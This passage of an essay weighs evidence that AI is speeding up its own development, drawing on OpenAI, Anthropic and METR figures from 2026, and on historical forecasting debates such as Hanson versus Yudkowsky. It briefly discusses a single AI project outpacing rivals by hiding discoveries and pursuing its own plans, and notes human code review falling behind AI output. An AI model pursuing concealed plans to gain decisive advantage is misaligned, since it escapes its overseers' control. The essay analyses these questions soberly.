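The 9 percent estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's near-even odds of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually become strong enough for an explosion if capability and efficiency kept improving at their recent rates. In his model, people limit progress less as AI learns to do more of the tasks.

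## What AI laboratories' own work shows so far

Only the companies building AI have the figures needed to test models of AI that improves AI. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published some of theirs. In November METR added an assessment based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. The gains in these documents range from less than twofold to 52-fold. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things: how many AI systems were at work, how much they produced, what they could do, or how quickly new models improved.

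### Three agent workdays for each human one

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI compared how long its agents ran with how long its research staff worked, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June 2026, the agents ran for less time in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

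This is about the closest published figure to a headcount of machine researchers, but it measures hours rather than results. An agent may do a person's daily work in one hour and spend the next on a dead end, and both hours count the same. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. In effect, the agents served as a large staff of programmers and technicians, while the researchers still decided what they should work on.

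Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it puts at 26 percent, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company put the share below 1 percent in February and used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, they don't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would get done only 1.35 times as fast.

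### From eight times the code to one and a half times the progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

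Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the standard economic model he started from, research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This figure changes little with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. If they substitute poorly, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so they must now code at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times the lines. If they substitute easily, researchers would code for most of the day and need only about a fivefold speed-up. Kwa gets figures between 2.75 and 2.91 across this range.

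Estimating the pace of AI progress requires two more corrections. First, AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa takes 1.83 as a shaky central value. Second, progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster coding doesn't supply. To account for this, Kwa borrows a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. Applying all the corrections in turn gives the following.

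| Quantity | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8.0 |
| Code, allowing for longer programs | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher, if coding was half the job | 2.1 |
| Pace of progress, with the same computing power | 1.5 |

Every step after the first depends on an assumption. Kwa thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate for the third line, though he notes that others at METR disagree. His calculation also assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most useful. He mentions some code his colleagues would never have written by hand, including a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. The gain is smaller if much of the new code is like that, and larger if AI also helps with reading, planning and writing up.

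### Where the extra code goes

Anthropic has no comparison group of engineers who went without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to having one. It studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues check before merging. These rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

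Some of that rise may have had causes that affected everybody at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though the team thinks these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

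Human review did not keep up with the extra code. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share they commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the extra code accomplished. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

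Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If coding had been the only obstacle to releasing software, releases should have risen about as much as coding activity. The steps that did not get faster came to limit the overall speed, as in the 40-day project in which experiments took ten days.

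### What staff believe about their own speed

People's estimates of their own gains are much higher than most of these results. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate of about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. By October, informal polls on the company's chat system averaged about 12 times as much output for its best internal model, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

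There are good reasons to discount such answers. In early 2025 METR had experienced open-source developers do a randomly chosen set of tasks with AI and the rest without it. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) thinks newer tools probably do speed developers up, but its follow-up experiment could not show by how much. METR paid developers less than before, which changed who took part, and some ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to measure.

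Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In a METR (2026) survey, people who use AI at work reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of what they produced. People who work faster may be taking on tasks that were not worth doing before. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the level of risk from automated research, partly because of the survey's size and framing.

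### A 52-fold gain on a fixed task

Anthropic's most dramatic figure measures Claude's ability to speed up code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

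The models clearly became much better at this task. But Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not measure a gain in the speed of real training. The code for a company's largest training runs is presumably far less inefficient, because engineers have already spent years on it. The task also suits a fast worker, since a timer shows after every attempt whether the last change helped. We therefore can't tell from the result how much of the improvement came from better ideas and how much from trying more of them.

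A second test had the same ambiguity. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent. But the agents worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, so some of the difference could have come from the extra time. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

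### Judgment about what to try next

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models only the work up to that point, then had another Claude compare each model's suggestion with what the researcher did. It judged the model's suggestion better in 51 percent of comparisons for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and in 64 percent for Mythos Preview.

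The human had chosen badly at these moments, so the results overstate the models' ability. At 127 other moments, when the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still informative because every model faced the same moments, but it is small compared with the jump from 3 to 52.

Open-ended projects are harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but few of the companies' own tests have human judges who know the questions so well.

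### The time horizon runs out of tasks

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of work than any of these tests. It is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. A model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish a 12-hour task in a fraction of that time, so the horizon measures ability rather than speed, though only on tasks with a clear goal.

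By this measure, ability has grown greatly. Anthropic cites a horizon of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 about two years later. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months. For models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and Anthropic puts it at roughly four months.

So progress sped up around 2024, but we can't tell from the horizon whether it sped up again in 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that Opus 4.6 is slightly above the newer trend at 50 percent reliability, well within the margin of error, and about on the trend at 80 percent. METR could say only that the next important model, Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the upper end of what the existing tasks can measure.

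### Has progress as a whole sped up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not reach a ceiling so easily, because it estimates the difficulty of each test together with the capability of each model. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90 percent faster than before. The pace has been steady since then, with the best score rising from 150 in August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year.

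AI-written code can hardly explain the acceleration of 2024, because Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code in early 2025. A new training method, devised by people, explains it much better. Epoch adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

How much AI has since sped up work inside the companies is disputed. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Mythos Preview, as quoted by Kwa, that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, with the gains mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. By September, Anthropic was reporting a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the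 Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed check by outsiders. METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data, including test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

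| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models | 1.4 |

The last two rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would come from the low baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also worried that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

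The estimate also depends on the unreleased models, which raised it from an earlier 1.7. Zvi, who accepts that progress has accelerated, grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. With so few recent data points, it is hard to tell a single jump from a lasting change in the growth rate.

METR is confident that a faster increase in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. If that is right, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra year's progress made each year, which alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. This is just short of the doubling that Anthropic denied in its April documentation, and is compatible with Amodei's claim that the feedback has started. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold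 of "dramatic acceleration".

Readers outside the company can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. A speed-up factor near 1.5 or 2 now seems more likely than no acceleration, at least at Anthropic.

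### More workers, after better ones

So far, AI seems to speed up the research itself mainly by adding more workers, and by doing tasks that people have already defined faster. At least at OpenAI, agents work more hours than the staff do, but people choose the problems and often have to step in. Over half of the successful tasks there that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports a finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

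Yet the extra AI workers became useful only because they were more capable. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of 4 minutes, so a thousand copies of it would have been little help on a task that takes a person a day. AI models have therefore gone through an intelligence acceleration, at least on tasks with clear goals. People did most of the work that produced this acceleration, which has no parallel among the farmers or clerks of earlier transitions.

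Good's feedback loop requires that more capable machines speed up the next gain in capability. METR's estimate is the best evidence yet that this has begun, but it can't separate the effect of better agents from the effect of more agents. To separate them, a company would have to run the same number of agents on a new model as on the old one, with the same computing power, and see whether the company's research still went faster.

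## How forecasters of AI reason from the past

METR's figures cover a few years at one company and can't show whether the acceleration will last or spread to the rest of the economy, so forecasters often turn to history. Some extend a curve, as von Foerster did with population. Others expect another jump like the ones that came with farming and industry. Still others take a cause that operated in the past, such as more people having more ideas, and work out what would happen if AI changed one part of it.

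The same past supports very different forecasts. US income per head has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and extending that trend gives 2 percent a year until 2100. Roodman's curve for world output since 10,000 BC reaches infinity around 2047. Sceptics' curves also fail. According to Fisher and Severini, Theodore Modis fitted a curve that levels off to internet use in 2005 and expected use to settle at about 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

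### Hanson's next growth mode

The most thorough argument about method took place in late 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in the power of one AI system.)

Hanson takes what psychologists call the outside view. People predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture each errand. Hanson thinks forecasters should likewise look at earlier singularities before they imagine how a future one might work. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, counts farming and industry as singularities but leaves out fire, writing and computers, because they did not change the basic rate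 of growth.

The article also points out that each switch took less time than the old economy had needed to double: a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so the next switch should take roughly a decade. In *ai risk again*, a blog post written after ChatGPT's release, Hanson expects the next switch to happen in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The economy might then double every few months or faster.

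The date is the weakest part of the forecast. In 2008 Hanson thought the world was "perhaps overdue" for another transition, but in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had estimated from the supply of and demand for investment that it was about a century and a half away. The method also gives little warning. If the switch takes only a decade, an economy 20 years away from it would look ordinary, so steady growth today is only weak evidence against the forecast.

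Hanson usually illustrates the next growth mode with "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. A company could turn money into skilled workers almost at once by buying computers to run more copies. Each em might be no more able than the person it was copied from, so most of the extra growth would come from adding workers faster.

### Curves made by the same kind of brain

In his answer, Yudkowsky borrows an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. For years, low unemployment in the United States had coincided with high inflation, so policymakers accepted more inflation to try to create more jobs. Employers and workers then came to expect inflation, and the pattern broke down. Lucas concluded that a pattern in the data may not hold when its causes change, so forecasters need to model those causes.

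Yudkowsky applies this to the whole record of technology. Brains of essentially the same design produced every growth rate since the first farms, and none of the gains went into making those brains larger, faster or better organised. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own thinking in these ways. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power showed the same doubling time even after machines had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chip design might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should. Minds running a million times faster than ours would live through the 2,400 years from Socrates to Alan Turing in less than a day, and he doubts they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

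This example shows that the trend could break, but not by how much. Fast minds would still have to wait for chip factories, and by 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster hardware to be a key part of an intelligence explosion. Computers have also helped design chips for decades, and although each generation was faster than the last, the doubling time did not shrink. Yudkowsky could reply that human thinking still limited the pace of the work. That is plausible, but it means the speed-up should come when machines take over the last important human tasks, which may be long after they take over most of them.

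Hanson's best reply is that new mechanisms are too easy to invent. He wants people to test an abstraction "nearby", where there is plenty of data, before they use it on a distant future. Economists have studied how output changes with more workers and capital, but nobody has measured what happens when a mind redesigns itself. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own yields only a direction, "way up". But he thinks Hanson's numbers err in a predictable direction, because they leave out every gain from better minds. Hanson answers that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't imply that it is negligible.

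Hanson and Yudkowsky each change one cause and keep the others. Hanson changes how quickly the number of workers can grow, and keeps the human mind because so much is known about it. Yudkowsky changes the mind. He informally ranks the returns as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", so he would rather spend computing power on better minds than on more of them. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won after four months against a team open to anyone on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and young chess stars coordinating the team. But the team played far better than its best members could have alone. Majority voting is also a poor way to combine ideas, so copies of an AI system that share their work directly might lose less when combining theirs.

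Hanson's method also has the problem of choosing which past to compare AI with. Hanson compares it with farming and industry, Kurzweil compares it with the progress of computer chips, and one of Yudkowsky's online critics compared it with beliefs that a new world was coming, which the critic said had never come true. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". The outside view works for Christmas shopping because the shopping is much the same every year. It is less reliable when people can't agree which earlier cases resemble the new one.

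### Tools that improve tools

Hanson opened the debate with a thought experiment he called UberTool. In it, a company claims to have found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can outcompete everyone else, and asks for investment. Hanson thought a sensible investor would want to know why this company would succeed when so many others had made better tools without taking over the world.

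He also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. Engelbart's group developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, and used its own inventions every day. But the group never pulled far ahead, and other companies eventually took up many of its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak, because a mouse only slightly helps an engineer design a better mouse and doesn't change the engineer's brain.

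Engelbart's case is good evidence that not every loop of self-improvement explodes. It is weaker evidence about loops that also improve the designer. AI coding agents are in between, because they do far more of the designer's work than a mouse does, but people still choose most of the problems.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about how concentrated an explosion would be. Hanson grants that farming and industry may each have grown from one underlying innovation, but notes that large parts of the world then grew together. He argues that a single AI project could overtake everyone else combined only if it kept its key discovery from its rivals, managed an enormous internal organisation and pursued plans of its own. He considers this possible but very unlike past experience.

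Yudkowsky explains whether those behind caught up in the past by how easily improvements spread. In 2013 China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3, because a country that is behind can import knowledge that others have already worked out. Early humans advanced far beyond chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not cross to the other species. He therefore asks whether improvements in AI will spread, as technology does, or remain where they arise, as those genetic improvements did.

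So far, advances in AI have spread, and competing companies have released systems of similar ability within months of one another, as Hanson would expect. In 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that open-source chess programs had sped up progress by sharing improvements, and said this had moved him towards Hanson's view. He still leaned towards a single winner, mainly because a discovery might lead to overwhelming superiority within days. A rival one week behind would then be too late, however freely people had shared their work before. No country or company has ever gained that much in a week, so history offers little guidance on this.

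### Davidson's three arguments

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses all three ways of reasoning from the past. He asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate, before 2100.

World economic growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around AD 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the second about 500, so Davidson notes that naive extrapolation suggests 30 percent within a few decades. But if the wait had shortened by the same factor again, the next rise would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. For the near future, Davidson gives more weight to the steadier record since 1900, because it is more recent and the data are better.

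Davidson's causal argument is stronger. He proposes that AI systems could restart the loop between people and ideas that Kremer described, by taking the place of the children that richer families stopped having. Standard growth models give a similar result if machines can replace workers. In a typical model, doubling the number of machines while keeping the same number of workers raises output by about 26 percent. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. Part of that output is then reinvested in more machines, and growth speeds up if better technology also makes each machine more productive.

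Davidson's last argument is that growth has accelerated before for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 steady years are not enough to exclude another acceleration. This is reasonable, but we can't derive a probability from it. If tenfold rises came at random, two in 7,000 years would suggest a chance of about 2 percent by 2100, while one in the 600 years since 1400 would suggest about 12 percent.

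He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. Stagnation was plausible too, he thought, because slower population growth would eventually mean fewer new researchers. He took seriously the objection that a few tasks machines can't do might hold back everything else.

Davidson's later work relies less on ancient history. In 2021 he treated accelerating growth as the default outcome once AI closed the feedback loop between output and new ideas. In his papers since 2025 with Eth, Houlden and others, acceleration depends on whether returns to research are high enough, and most of the evidence comes from recent software. He wrote his 2021 report partly to check an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who gave about even odds that AI would cause growth of 20 to 30 percent a year by 2050. In 2022 she moved the date for even odds to about 2040, partly because she now thought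 that AI able to automate research would be enough to cause such growth.

### A century in ten years, or forty years of rewiring

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply the past link between research effort and progress to AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. They conclude that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

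To show what that would mean, they ask readers to imagine the changes from 1925 to 2025 happening in one decade. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test would shrink to about eight months, with governments deciding no faster than they did in the 1940s. This exercise gives no reason to expect such a decade. The argument for expecting one depends on the growth figures, which measure hours of thinking and so don't show how much a shortage of experiments would slow research.

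In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity instead. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need decades to adapt to AI too, however quickly the systems improve. They also doubt that forecasters should focus on greater intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but far more power over the world, because they have better technology, and AI could add to that power in the same way.

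Their point about brains fits the evidence from farming, writing and industry. Electricity is a weaker guide to AI laboratories, where the people who build the tool are also its first users. At Anthropic, Claude took over most of the coding in little over a year. AI could therefore speed up AI research within a few years but take decades to change hospitals or building sites.

### Morris and the Neanderthals

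The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris draws on a much longer past. In the interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, he considers three futures: humanity dies out, turns into something very different, or carries on much as it is now. He thinks the last is staggeringly unlikely.

The history Morris describes includes reversals. At Sungir, north-east of Moscow, hunter-gatherers buried their dead more than 30,000 years ago with thousands of hand-drilled beads, wealth that archaeologists would normally associate with a powerful chief in a farming society. The custom then disappeared. States around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed about 1200 BC and took centuries to recover. Morris thinks later societies recovered faster because some regions always escaped the damage, but as the world becomes one connected system, fewer places may be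 left outside the next collapse.

He compares AI to human evolution, arguing that more intelligent kinds of human repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones and that Neanderthals could probably not even have conceived of the threat from *Homo sapiens*. This is one of the few historical arguments in which better thinking caused the change, but the example is doubtful. Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, and researchers still disagree about whether Neanderthals were less intelligent. There were also fewer of them, so population size may have mattered as much as ability.

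Morris also explains why rapid innovation hasn't raised growth in rich countries. He thinks new technologies are changing what it means to be human, and that growth is about to follow. He may be right, but he gives no date, so slow growth can never count against his view.

### Is the dispute about technology at all?

Fisher and Severini think that disagreements of this kind come from views of history more than from technical facts. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with sceptics. The two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovations will overcome new obstacles faster than the obstacles appear. Fisher and Severini say the answers are "not liable to scientific proof". They place the heavier burden on the transformationalists, who have to defend a positive answer to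 all three questions. They also warn that companies and governments that believe advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it, helping to make the belief come true.

They are right that technical knowledge alone isn't enough to decide which part of the past to compare AI with. Hanson and Yudkowsky knew the same facts about computers and still disagreed. But the question about obstacles is largely empirical. Bloom and colleagues measured how fast research gets harder, and METR has tried to measure how much AI offsets it. Such results can show that one side's account of the next few years was wrong, though they can't settle what will happen by 2100.

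### Telling more minds from better ones

Forecasters could make their disagreement easier to test by stating which kind of acceleration they expect. Yudkowsky suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so its researchers can sleep, it is limited mainly by their thinking, and faster minds would help it. But astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, so faster-thinking astronomers would mostly spend longer waiting for their turn.

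The expectations in the table follow from the earlier arithmetic of thinking and waiting.

| AI mainly brings | What limits growth | Need for experiments | Response of the wider economy | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More minds | Duplicated work and too few computers | Same number per result, many more in total | Broad, as fast as companies can add computers and reorganise | A new model gets much further than the old one with equal copies and running time |
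| Faster minds | Waiting for experiments, factories and people | Same number per result, but waiting takes up most of the time | Early in software and mathematics, late in physical work | Chains of dependent projects finish no sooner, even where nobody waits for experiments |
| Abler minds | The growing difficulty of each further improvement | Fewer per result | Uneven, with jumps when AI can first do a valuable task | An older model matches the new one when it gets more copies or more time |

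The economic response is the hardest part to interpret. If factories and hospitals change slowly, the cause could be weak AI or a delay in adoption like that of electric motors.

### What forecasters say in 2026

Most current forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do. Forecasters define AGI so differently that their dates are hard to compare.

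The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance of such agreement by 2050.

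Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two questions with less demanding criteria. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-only Turing test, do well on school mathematics and a language test, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a harder Turing test, do well on knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a model car.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Estimate | Use of long-run history |
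|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, after ChatGPT | World economy doubles every few months | After a transition in the next few centuries | Growth modes |
| Survey of economists, cited by Davidson | Yearly growth of income per head to 2100 | 2.1 percent on average | Data for 1900–2000 only |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Each user chooses |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Each user chooses |
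| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Each respondent chooses |

The economists all thought it at least 90 percent likely that average growth would stay below 5 percent a year. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates, and did not ask about explosive growth or mention AI as a possible cause. They might have answered differently if they had seen growth rates since 10,000 BC.

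Surveys of AI researchers can have the opposite bias. Fisher and Severini point out that the survey behind Bostrom's estimates in *Superintelligence* had a response rate of only 31 percent, and that about two-thirds of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. People who attend AGI conferences are more likely than others to expect AGI soon.

Much of the recent debate doesn't draw on the agricultural or industrial revolutions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* considers AI companies' revenue, METR's time horizon, a capability index, AI's role in building AI, its poor results at running a business, a mathematical breakthrough, and smaller gains than expected from giving models more time to think. This evidence is much better than anything known about Neolithic growth, but it covers only a few years, so a forecaster who uses it still has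 to decide how long the trends will last.
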